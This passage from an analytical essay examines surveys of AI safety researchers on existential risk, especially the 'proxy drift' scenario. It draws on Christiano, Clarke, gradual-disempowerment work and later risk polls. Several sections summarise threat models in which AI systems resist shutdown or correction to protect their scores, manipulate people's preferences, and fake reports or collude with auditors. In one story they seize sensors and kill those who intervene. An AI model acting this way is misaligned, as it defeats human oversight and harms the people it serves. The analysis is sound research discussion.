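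The 30% is invented, and AI researchers may have done better than the mechanics. Unclear categories could also have had the opposite effect, by leading some respondents to put variations on proxy drift under "other".

### What happens when one danger becomes three

A list can also divide one possibility into several. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012) that people judged a branch of a fault tree more important when they saw it split into two branches.

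Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general theory to explain results like this in 1994. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, and that an event seems more likely when its description lists its parts. In one of their experiments, people put the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58% on average. Others gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and any other natural cause, which averaged 22%, 18% and 33%, for a total of 73%.

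The 2020 questionnaire divided misaligned AI into three scenarios, while "other" covered everything the organisers had left out. Respondents might have given misalignment less in total if it had been a single option. This would affect any comparison between misaligned AI and human conflict more than the comparison between proxy drift and influence-seeking, because those two scenarios had one option each.

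### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed a simpler mechanism that could produce many of these results. They suggested that people start by giving every listed option the same probability and then adjust for what they know, but don't adjust enough. Their answers therefore depend on the number of options and how they are grouped, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found that the effect was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible to it.

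Sometimes a change of wording is enough to change the probability people give. "Will Sunday be the hottest day of next week?" can sound like a choice between yes and no, which suggests one half, while "Which day will be hottest?" brings seven days to mind and suggests one seventh. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested pairs of questions like this in 2003. In one study, 49% of the people who got the wording with many options answered with exactly one divided by the number of those options, compared with 19% of the people who got the yes-or-no wording.

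The effect persisted even when people had some relevant information. In another of their studies, people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and estimated the applicant's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested a choice between success and failure, and 23% when it suggested a choice among all the applicants.

These experiments were small, and the one about the job applicant had only 73 people. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans. Most of the results held up, including the one about the applicant, but the effects were weaker. One of the original questions and a study of real bets did not consistently show the effect. In the original study of bets, 23% of people took the riskier bet under one wording and 11% under the other.

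In 2020, the mean for each of the five named scenarios was close to an equal share of 16.7%, and the median total for the three misalignment scenarios was exactly 50%, the same as an equal division would give. From these figures alone, we can't tell whether the respondents had any opinion about which scenarios were more likely.

A small model shows what a pull of this sort does. Let *w* be how far someone leans towards equal shares, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and let *n* be the number of options. Then

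reported probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × (100% / *n*).

Someone who believes that proxy drift deserves 10% but leans halfway towards equal shares will report

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 16.7% = 13.3%

with six options. If the organisers had offered only proxy drift, AI systems that seek power, and everything else, the same person would have reported

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 33.3% = 21.7%.

The belief is the same, but the second answer is more than half as high again as the first.

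### How strong the pull could have been

But individual respondents' answers were far from equal, and the averages came out similar partly because different people favoured different scenarios.

If the model is right, the published figures limit how strong the pull towards equal shares can have been. A person who leans halfway towards equal shares will report at least 8.3% for each of six options, even one they consider impossible. To report 5% or less for any option, a person must lean no more than 30% of the way. According to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, so the example of leaning halfway is too extreme for most respondents.

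If every answer had been pulled 30% of the way towards an equal share for each option, the most that these answers allow, the published mean of 18% for proxy drift would reflect a mean belief of 18.6%. The pull would have changed the figure very little because 18% is already close to an equal share. With the same pull, the mean would have been about 23% if the list had three options and about 16% if it had ten.

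The model assumes that people lean equally towards every option, and they may not. A respondent could think two scenarios unlikely, give them 5% each, and then split the remaining 90% evenly among the other four, at 22.5% each, because they had no idea how to compare them. The organisers could look for this pattern in the individual answers, but the published summary is not detailed enough to show it.

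The list of options probably shifted the answers by a few percentage points. That is more than proxy drift's 2-point lead over each of the other misalignment scenarios, but far too little to make proxy drift either a negligible worry or the main one. Whether to count only drastic losses or any permanent loss could matter more, as could how to treat futures in which drift leads to a takeover.

### What Clarke would have done differently

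Clarke came to think that most of the questions had been too specific for the subject. Asking "What is the probability of this scenario?" is only useful if everybody has the same scenario in mind, and many of the concepts were too vague for that. His example was "existential catastrophe", which is vaguer than something like a loss of at least 10% of the value of the future. Respondents could interpret a vague term differently, and the organisers would then average answers to what were in effect different questions without noticing.

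The team did notice one such failure. They wanted to learn which arguments had led researchers to work on AI risk, and divided the arguments into "general" and "specific" ones. Some respondents rejected the distinction and others misunderstood it, so the team couldn't draw clear conclusions from the answers.

Clarke did not think sharper definitions would have solved the problem, because he doubted that the great majority of participants would accept any existing way of dividing up the subject. He recommended mixing specific questions with open ones, such as what people would expect the major causes of an AI catastrophe to have been. Several readers of the results had told the team that the answers to its two open questions were the most interesting part.

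He also thought the team should have seriously considered interviews. An interviewer can check that both people mean the same thing, ask about the reasoning behind an answer, and fix a bad question before the next interview. Interviews take longer per person, but the field had so few researchers that interviewing a good part of them might have taken less time than perfecting a questionnaire. For proxy drift, an interviewer could have asked respondents what "some influence" meant to them and where they had counted a takeover that followed a period of drift.

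A member of the survey team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, replied that open questions have serious drawbacks too. People who answer in their own words may be using different concepts, so their answers can be just as hard to compare. Sorting those answers into categories also leaves a lot of room for subjective judgement. Researchers can fix the categories in advance, but that again forces people's views into categories that may not fit.

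Open questions also take much more effort to answer. Respondents who get tired or annoyed may rush the other questions, skip them or give up, and those who give up are unlikely to be a random sample. Making the open questions optional helps only partly. The specialist had seen people write several very long answers to optional questions and then complain about how long the survey took. He suggested running separate studies, either interviews to develop hypotheses and then a survey to test them, or a broad survey and then interviews to examine the details.

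## Whether the proxy-drift scenario really leaves out power-seeking

The questionnaire's description of proxy drift fitted both AI systems that never resist human control and AI systems that resist every attempt to change their targets, so a researcher who gave it 18% in August 2020 may have pictured either. Even Clarke, one of the organisers, found Part 1 of *What failure looks like* more confusing than Part 2, and he published an essay a month after the survey to try to clarify it.

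### What would make the loss permanent

AI systems don't directly cause human extinction in Part 1 of Christiano's essay, so the story describes an existential catastrophe only if people can never regain their influence. Christiano says little about why they couldn't. Clarke (2020) proposed five mechanisms that could make that loss permanent in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*.

The first is competition. A police chief may realise that a predictive algorithm treats some people unfairly, but the algorithm is cheaper than hiring staff to think about fairness, and the department has crime targets to meet. If the chief drops the algorithm and reported crime rises, the chief's career suffers. All departments might be better off if they gave up such algorithms together, but no department gains by doing so first.

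Regulatory capture comes next, because people who profit from the systems will lobby to keep them. Clarke's example was Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to rein it in.

The third mechanism is ambiguity about whether anything is wrong. AI systems would be improving the figures people use to judge how society is doing. Someone who thinks all is well can cite economic growth, health statistics and reported life satisfaction, while someone who disagrees may have only a vague sense that life could be better.

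Clarke illustrated dependency by asking readers to imagine research showing that electricity will eventually make the future worse. People would probably look for flaws in the research and ways to modify the grid, but they would hardly give up electricity. Dependence on AI could go deeper, because a society whose doctors and lawyers are mostly AI systems would close most of its medical and law schools to save money, and after a while few people would know how to practice medicine or law.

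The last mechanism is opposition by the AI systems themselves. In the milder form, the systems make the world look better than it is, or change what people want, because this improves their scores. In the stronger form, they resist being switched off or given new goals. A system whose target is how safe people say they feel has a reason to prevent its own shutdown if being switched off would make people feel less safe.

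Of the five mechanisms, only opposition requires AI systems to work against people, and only its stronger form clearly amounts to seeking power. But Clarke's argument depends heavily on opposition. After describing the other four mechanisms, he asked whether people wouldn't eventually notice the problem and put up with the retraining and disruption needed to fix it. He answered that the AI systems might stop them. Without opposition, dependency would have to make the loss permanent more or less on its own.

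The historical cases he chose don't settle whether it could. Competition, lobbying and ambiguity all delayed action on climate change, but the irreversible part of climate change is physical. Farming is a better test of dependency. It arguably made the average person's life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet. Yet a farming community could not go back to foraging once its population had grown and its people had lost the skills, even though no technology was acting to stop them. The harm eventually passed for most of humanity, so the lock-in was very long but not permanent.

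Clarke thought the colonisation of New Zealand was a fairly close analogy to proxy drift. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. A tribe that refused risked destruction by neighbours who had guns, and trade at first made the Māori richer. But the land let more settlers come, and once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872 the British had a great deal of influence over the future of a country where the Māori had been the only inhabitants a century earlier.

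Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote about the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed that New Zealand was a good analogy. He added in a comment under Clarke's essay that dependency and opposition were his main reasons for expecting lock-in, and that the other three mechanisms were relevant but less important. His view makes the idea of a catastrophe without power-seeking harder to defend, because opposition means resistance by AI systems. So does the analogy, because the British wanted land and control and used force to get them.

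Shah was less convinced that people would fail to see what was happening. Clarke had argued that officials who tamper with statistics tend to get caught, whereas machine-learning systems are hard to interpret. Shah replied that a machine-learning system is easier to inspect than a human brain, and that AI systems would probably replace individual workers, not whole institutions, during the period when people could still prevent the failure. Another commenter objected that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. Clarke accepted Shah's point about individual workers but thought competition might push organisations towards designs that are harder to understand. If Shah is right, people would have more time to object, and drift would be less likely to become permanent unless the AI systems resisted.

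Even a permanent loss might not be a catastrophe. Clarke listed four possible outcomes:

- Humans slowly go extinct, much as insects do today.
- Disease and ageing are gone, but people have no real freedom and spend their lives in addictive virtual worlds.
- Life is better than today, although human values are only one influence among many and people can use about 1% of the resources in reach of civilisation.
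- Life is much better than today, because people corrected the proxies along the way and captured much of what they value.

He thought Christiano had something like the third outcome in mind but didn't see why it should be the most likely. A respondent who expected the fourth outcome would have had little reason to count it as an existential catastrophe, no matter how much the proxies had drifted.

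### When a system that serves a proxy starts to seek power

Clarke thinks that how strongly an AI system would resist depends on how general it is. An automated police service that has to minimise the number of complaints by the end of each day wouldn't run a ten-year campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless, because that wouldn't reduce complaints that day. But it might give better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system with a longer horizon could distract people who were trying to organise, cut funding for research into better AI systems, or undermine the leaders of the opposition.

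A society that used only the first kind of system might suffer from bad proxies without facing any bid for power. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that such a society would last. She commented that systems that plan far ahead in the real world promise large economic, political and military gains. Because each user benefits in the short term, many would deploy these systems even if the combined result were disastrous. In her view, competition leads people to build systems that seek power, even though competition itself doesn't require power-seeking.

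Donald Hobson, another commenter, argued that almost any easily measured goal ends in human extinction if a system optimises it hard enough. A system optimising for less crime might begin by improving schools and cutting lead pollution, but no sharp line separates these from rewiring people's brains to make them obey the law. The world that scores highest on a crude measure will look nothing like the present one. Humans exist only under quite specific conditions, so Hobson thought they would disappear unless some AI system deliberately preserved them. The systems could wipe out humanity without hating anybody, either as a side effect or while fighting each other for resources.

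Hobson was describing the end of the process, and he allowed for decades in which things go wrong while humans are still around. He also assumes that the systems are powerful enough to remake the world and have goals with no natural stopping point, neither of which is true of the automated police service. But if he is right about general systems, proxy drift without power-seeking is only an early stage of a catastrophe in which AI systems take everything.

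### Part 1 as a slow takeover

By 2021 Clarke had come to read Part 1 as a story of AI takeover, and he and Martin included it among the seven prominent takeover stories they compared. They defined a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems with goals that are bad by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. A society could reach that point by handing over one decision after another, so a takeover in this sense doesn't require anyone to seize power.

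But they also described the AI systems in all seven stories, including Part 1, as highly agentic and generally capable. By "agentic" they meant, roughly, good at making and carrying out plans. They found it hard to imagine AI systems taking control of the future if those systems planned worse than people, though they left open whether such systems could cause an existential catastrophe in some other way. So they didn't take Part 1 to be about the automated police service.

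They placed a newer story by Christiano, "Another (outer) alignment failure story", next to Part 1. "Outer" refers to the goal that developers train a system on, rather than the goal the system learns. In this story, the systems learn to pursue a natural version of that training goal, which is to produce results that people will judge to be good, but people can judge a result to be good when it isn't.

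At first the failures are small. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond sensibly by auditing the auditors, adding cameras and penalising any system later found to have deceived them. This works for a while, but the economy becomes too complicated for people to check. Machines take over the checking, and their only real aim is that nobody reports a problem. Finally the machines take control of the sensors and data centres, and feed themselves images of perfect news forever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

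These machines take power only because controlling the cameras is an easier way to get perfect reports than making the world good. Christiano described each machine in the story as misaligned, so the disaster isn't the result of aligned systems interacting badly.

Clarke and Martin thought the main difference from Part 1 was how much of the world the systems' measures captured. In Part 1 the measures are so broad and well chosen that it would be hard to kill everyone without the measures detecting it. Clarke and Martin put the chance that the AI systems would leave some humans alone at perhaps 50:50, although those humans would still have lost most of their control. In the newer story the measures are easier to manipulate, so the systems can take over sooner and survivors are much less likely.

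The exclusion in the survey's description of proxy drift would not have ruled out the newer story. That story involves many systems, so it isn't the Superintelligence scenario, and its machines have the goals their developers trained them to have, so it isn't quite the influence-seeking scenario either. It appeared after the survey, but a respondent who imagined something similar in 2020 could reasonably have counted it as proxy drift, even with the violent ending.

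Christiano thought it somewhat unlikely that AI systems would generalise so neatly from their training. He saw a good chance that they would instead end up with quite different goals and conspire against humans much earlier. The scenario would then be about influence-seeking rather than proxies, however people interpret Part 1.

### Losing control when nobody attempts a takeover

Later writers have tried to show that humanity could lose its influence even if no AI system tries to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. All three have also always needed people to function, which makes this second reason easy to overlook.

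In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up around 60% of economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI systems did most of the work, much of that income would stop reaching workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would resemble one funded by oil, with little financial need to keep its citizens productive or content. Automated forces might carry out orders that soldiers and police officers could refuse. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

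Kulveit and colleagues expect the obvious remedies to create new problems. A state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Firms and countries that kept humans in charge would lose ground to those that didn't. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose influence. In the more extreme one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, even though the economy is booming.

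Gradual disempowerment could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked. This differs greatly from Christiano's scenario, which assumes that developers can't get AI systems to do what people intend. Gradual disempowerment also fits poorly with the survey's description of proxy drift, which specified AI systems pursuing easy-to-measure goals. A respondent who expected aligned systems to make people economically irrelevant might well have chosen "other scenarios".

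*Gradual Disempowerment* still describes plenty of power-seeking, but people and institutions do most of it. Companies lobby against regulation, states compete for military advantage, and anyone with influence over the economy has a growing incentive to use it to shape politics or culture. The argument leaves out a deliberate grab for power by AI systems. This may seem a minor omission to a reader who thinks that companies run almost entirely by AI are themselves AI systems in every way that matters.

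Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another way a catastrophe could happen without a takeover. In her example, set in 2040, fake videos and targeted propaganda have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch everyone. None of these problems would end civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents, markets crash, people who no longer trust their institutions riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

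She considers the objection that humanity has often survived and recovered from the collapse of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but an existential catastrophe also requires that the world be unable to recover, and the pandemic doesn't show that. She answers the complaint that her model is too complex to predict anything by saying that the complexity is real and that researchers should build simulations and monitor for warning signs.

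Her scenario also resembles proxy drift less than its slow beginning suggests. It depends mainly on an orchestrated attack and wars between people, and AI systems optimizing bad measures play little part. A respondent in 2020 could have classified it as misuse, war or "other".

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that both accounts make technology the driving force and treat society as sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening and act on it, sometimes before it happens. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the run that ruins it, and the expectation of powerful AI could likewise set off large political conflicts before the technology arrives. The path might then branch, reverse or change abruptly.

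The two accounts contain more resistance than he suggests. In Kasirzadeh's, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons why they might fail. But he is right that assuming resistance fails is an assumption about politics, and the history of technology includes cases where it succeeded and cases where it didn't. The objection matters most for the strictest version of proxy drift. If people organise against AI systems that pursue bad proxies, they may win, and then the harm isn't permanent. If they lose because the systems fight back, the catastrophe involves power-seeking after all. Drift alone is enough only if people don't resist in time, or if competition and dependency defeat them.

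### Three readings of the same answer

The description in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* allows at least three readings, and they have very different consequences for the drift-only share.

| Reading | Why people can't recover | Does the answer count as drift-only? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system seeks power | Competition, dependency and the failure of politics | Yes, all of it |
| AI systems seek power only to serve their proxies | They resist correction because it would lower their scores | No |
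| Any slow loss of control | Any of these causes, or people becoming economically unnecessary | Only part of it |

If every respondent read the scenario the first way, the mean of 18% would be the drift-only share, apart from the effects of the wording and the list of options. The first reading is the most literal, because the description doesn't mention AI systems resisting anyone. It is also the reading under which it is hardest to argue that the catastrophe would be permanent.

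The second reading fits the source better, since Christiano's Part 1 ends with AI systems collectively opposing reform. The description's exclusion didn't cover systems that resist shutdown to protect a score. Clarke's writing from September 2020 and 2021 also favours this reading. If every respondent shared it, the 18% figure would accurately measure belief in proxy drift, but the share for drift alone would be zero.

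The third is the broadest, and many people now use similar language. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a category for gradual loss of control, which it describes as unintentional and involving many agents. In its worked example, AI displaces human labour until people can't afford to meet their basic needs, which doesn't depend on a badly chosen measure. Some respondents in 2020 may have read the scenario this broadly and counted any slow erosion of human influence as proxy drift. Others clearly didn't, since they described gradual erosion under "other scenarios".

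Respondents probably differed, and some may never have separated the first two readings. Suppose that each reading accounted for 6 of the 18 percentage points, and that half of the points from the third concerned drifting proxies with no AI system seeking power. The drift-only share would then be

6 + 0 + 3 = 9%,

half of the published figure. With the survey's median of 10% for the total risk from AI, the unconditional probability would fall from 1.8% to 0.9%. The split is invented, and the published answers can't show whether the real one was kinder to the drift-only story or harsher.

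The probability of losing control without any AI system seeking power could still be higher than the drift-only figure, because it also includes cases like gradual disempowerment in which the AI systems have no bad proxies. Respondents who took the description literally could only count those cases under "other". So a researcher who is very worried about gradual disempowerment today may not disagree with one who gave proxy drift 5% in 2020.

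## Surveys that asked safety researchers for the total risk

The 2020 survey suggests a probability of roughly 1 to 4% for a catastrophe from proxy drift alone, depending on whether one uses medians or means. That estimate depends as much on the total risk from AI as on proxy drift's share of it. Later surveys of safety researchers mostly asked about the total, and their respondents gave much higher figures than the 2020 respondents had. But the questions combined proxy drift with AI takeover, and one excluded part of proxy drift.

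### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a short survey to about 117 people working on long-term risk from AI, and 44 replied. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy to pass the survey on to colleagues who worked on the subject.

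AI Impacts reproduces both questions in its list of surveys. Each asked how likely it was that "the overall value of the future" would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of a particular cause. In the first question, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the second, it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median answer to the first question was 20% and the mean was about 30%. For the second, the median was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

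For the first question, Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that had made a huge research effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years. Several respondents said they gave this question a lower answer than the second because research alone might not be enough. One, who answered 26% to the first and 66% to the second, thought that developers might implement a solution badly or not at all, that safer systems might lose out to more capable ones, or that the problem might have no solution.

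Another respondent gave a higher answer to the first question (10%) than to the second (5%). This person reasoned that such a large research effort might also fix failures of coordination between people, and mentioned nuclear war, climate change and the "production web", a story in which automated companies gradually come to run the economy for each other's benefit. The production web closely resembles proxy drift, so at least one respondent counted something like proxy drift as a failure of research but not as a case of AI doing what its deployers didn't want.

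### When the deployer wanted the metric

Whether proxy drift counts under the second question depends on what the deployers wanted. If a police chief who wants less crime tells an AI system to reduce recorded crime, the system might do so by classifying thefts as minor. The chief didn't want that, so any resulting loss counts. But if the chief only wants a lower number, as the commanders in Washington had reason to in 1969 when their jobs depended on it, the system has done what its deployer wanted. The loss then doesn't count, even though the city's residents are no better off than in the first case.

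Christiano's own version of the story mostly belongs under the second question, because he assumes that developers can't build systems that try to do what their users want. But some of his examples don't fit neatly there. A company that deploys AI to raise its profits may be content with profits that come from manipulating consumers. If enough deployers get what they asked for in this way, the public can lose its influence over the future even though no deployer has reason to complain.

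One respondent answered 56% to the second question, taking it to be about AI systems that do things that are systematically bad for the future. They noted that the literal meaning is different, since the people deploying AI may themselves want things that make the future worse, and said they would answer about 38% to the literal question. Proxy drift falls entirely under the first reading but only partly under the literal one, and nobody knows how many of the other 43 respondents used each reading.

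A system might also change what its deployers want. People who spend years with a system that optimises their reported satisfaction may end up approving of the result. One respondent counted futures in which AI shapes human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfies them, but wasn't sure these were typical examples of a drastic loss. Another asked whether "wanted" meant people's current values or the values they would hold after reflection. If it meant current values, drift could stop counting once the system had manipulated people into being happy with it.

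The word "drastically" was also open to interpretation. A respondent who answered 20% to both questions noted that a future could be far better than the present and still fall drastically short of what was possible, and said their answer was a compromise between that reading and the destruction of the world. Bensinger himself used a fairly low threshold, saying in the discussion of the results that losing 10% of the galaxies humanity could reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe. Ord's definition requires that most of humanity's potential be gone and very little remain. Many of the milder outcomes of proxy drift fall between these two standards. If people corrected their proxies along the way and kept 70% of the future's value, for example, that would be a catastrophe by Bensinger's standard but a success, or nearly one, by Ord's.

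### A part larger than the whole

Respondents in 2020 put the total risk from AI, including war and misuse, at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Bensinger's second question was only about AI systems that don't do what people want. That risk should be smaller than the total, but the answers had a median of 30% and a mean of 40%.

The difference has a large effect on any estimate for proxy drift. In the 2020 survey, proxy drift had 36% of the probability that respondents gave to misaligned AI. Applying that share to Bensinger's second question gives

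30% × 36% = 10.8%

with the median, and about 14% with the mean. With the 2020 survey's own totals, the figures were 1.8% and about 4%. Combining two surveys in this way assumes that Bensinger's respondents would have divided up the risk as the 2020 respondents did, and that they counted all of proxy drift under his second question. Neither assumption is safe. But if the higher total is the right one, even a modest share for proxy drift makes it a serious risk.

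Part of the gap comes from who answered. MIRI employed 5 of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020. The MIRI respondents' mean answer to the first question was 70%, against about 19% for people who named another employer, according to the discussion under *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*. On the second question the means were 80% and 28%. MIRI's larger share of respondents doesn't explain the whole gap, because the people from other organisations still had a median of 26% on the second question, more than twice the 2020 figure for a broader risk.

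The format of the answers may have contributed to the difference between the surveys' results. Bensinger let people write in any number, while the 2020 organisers offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. He thought respondents would take such a list as a sign that low answers were normal. Clarke, replying for the 2020 team, suspected that "existential catastrophe" sounds less likely than a future that is drastically worse than it could have been. He also suspected that some of his respondents had taken the term to mean extinction, despite the instructions. If they did, they would also have left proxy drift out of their totals.

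Bensinger said he may have influenced the answers. The survey grew out of a public argument in which he had defended high estimates, and respondents who followed it knew his view. Respondents to the 2020 survey may have felt pressure to give lower estimates. One researcher recalled feeling odd about giving 65% to outcomes they expected reputable colleagues to put at 10%, but gave 65% anyway.

Researchers can also misjudge opinion in their own field. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the one in his first question. Of the 19 respondents who best fitted that description, 11 (58%) did.

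### The 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people attending its Summit on Existential Security in February 2026. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. The organisers asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and all were between 5% and 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

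This question covers proxy drift better than Bensinger's did, because it counts any permanent loss of human influence that happens by 2100 and is severe enough to be called disempowerment, whatever the deployers wanted. But it doesn't mention AI, so the answers also include the risk from pandemics, nuclear wars and anything else that might end humanity's control of its future. One respondent wrote that extinction would be hard to bring about and that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

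The respondents defined disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, but added that such a future wouldn't necessarily be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it. A third counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and hardly any human values survive. The last two might well disagree about whether the ending of Christiano's Part 1 counts as disempowerment.

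The survey sets an upper limit on the probability respondents could give to proxy drift, because no one can consistently think that disempowerment through proxy drift is more likely than disempowerment or extinction from all causes. If every respondent counted severe drift as disempowerment, the median probability for it by 2100 can't be above 25%, or the mean above 34%. The survey doesn't set a lower limit, because a respondent who answered 25% could have been thinking only of proxy drift or only of a takeover by hostile AI.

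### What the attendees wanted to fund

The organisers also asked whether people who work on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, compared with what those problems receive now. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

Work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to set up something like a permanent authoritarian state, received the strongest support, with a mean score of +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more spent on it. "Better futures" work, which aims to improve the future beyond ensuring survival, scored +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger the field is best known for, scored −0.14, so respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on it.

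The answers behind that average differed by when respondents expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. People who expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less and account for nearly all of the negative score.

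The written results don't mention a category for gradual loss of control. Someone worried about proxy drift might have voted for more work on misaligned takeover if they saw drift as a slow takeover, or on better futures if they expected people to survive in a world that falls far short of its potential. AI-enabled human takeover is a poorer match because it involves people seizing power on purpose. In their memos for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that lock-in deserved much more attention, but they discussed it together with authoritarian rule and concentrated power as a risk from *aligned* AI.

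Even a category for proxy drift wouldn't have shown how likely respondents thought it was, because the value of extra spending depends on how much it would reduce a risk, not on the risk's size. For example, a researcher might put misaligned takeover at 20% and human takeover at 5%. They might also think that another $10 million would lower the first by only 0.01 percentage points, because hundreds of people already work on it, but would lower the second by 0.05 points, because hardly anyone does. This researcher should vote to move money towards human takeover, even though they consider it a quarter as likely.

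Some respondents said they reasoned like this. One focused on which problems seemed most neglected, since all of them were extremely important. Another wanted less of the community's money to go to AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, whereas the same agencies might be a source of authoritarian rule. Respondents' choices of field follow a similar pattern. They could name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, and advocacy and policy came out near the top. Technical AI safety research came tenth of fourteen, chosen by 15%, but this probably doesn't mean respondents thought technical failures were unlikely.

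A commenter on the results gave another reason not to be surprised by the negative score for misaligned takeover. Some attendees may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of almost everything. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another, and the largest existing programme is the obvious place to cut.

### Who was invited and what they had read

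More seriously, the same commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas, and had given them memos by prominent members of the group, several of which argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. He said the organisers then polled the attendees and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

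One of the organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it. He confirmed that some talks and some of the most popular memos had stressed human takeover, and that some people had answered the survey after seeing them. But he thought the effect was smaller than the critic implied. The organisers had recommended particular memos only at the beginning, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes instead. He believed many people had answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though he didn't have complete data.

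The reading list is a reason to discount the funding scores more than the 25%, because the disputed memos were about which risks to prioritise. The selection of attendees affects both. Another commenter listed five groups that the invitations might have missed, including MIRI, academic machine learning, and researchers who study interactions among many AI systems and social institutions. The last of these would matter most for proxy drift. An attendee estimated that about half of the five groups were decently represented.

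### Later surveys and the missing split

By May 2023 there had been at least three surveys of AI safety and governance experts, but AI Impacts knew of only two, Bensinger's and the one from 2020. Another was Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In late 2022, 107 of the 229 specialists invited to take it answered questions about 53 possible goals for the field, the total existential risk from AI, and their preferred plan for avoiding it. Rethink Priorities put the results in an online folder, with conditions on how readers may share them.

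Conjecture (2023), an AI safety company, came closer to separating the causes when it polled 23 of its own staff in April 2023. Respondents estimated the probability that "human inability to control" advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In a second question, they estimated the probability of that result from any AI-related cause, including deliberate misuse. Severe proxy drift counts under both questions, even if the deployers wanted the metric, because people can no longer control the systems they depend on.

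| Survey | Risk it asked about | Median | Mean | Does proxy drift count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Any existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% | Yes, if the loss is drastic |
| May 2021, first question | Drastic loss from too little technical research | 20% | about 30% | If research would have prevented it |
| May 2021, second question | Drastic loss from AI not doing what deployers wanted | 30% | about 40% | Not if they wanted the metric |
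| April 2023, first question | Extinction or severe disempowerment through inability to control AI | 70% | 59% | Yes, if severe |
| April 2023, second question | The same outcomes from any AI cause | 80% | 71% | Yes, if severe |
| February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% | Yes, if it amounts to disempowerment |

The very high figures from 2023 come from one small company whose staff had chosen to work on this problem, so they are weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. The rows also can't be read as a trend, because the questions and the respondents changed each time.

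A search for surveys from 2021 to 2026 that asked safety researchers to divide the risk among scenarios found none, so *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* still appears to be the only direct evidence of its kind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tries to explain why some experts put the chance of catastrophe near zero and others at 99%, but those estimates are also of the total risk.

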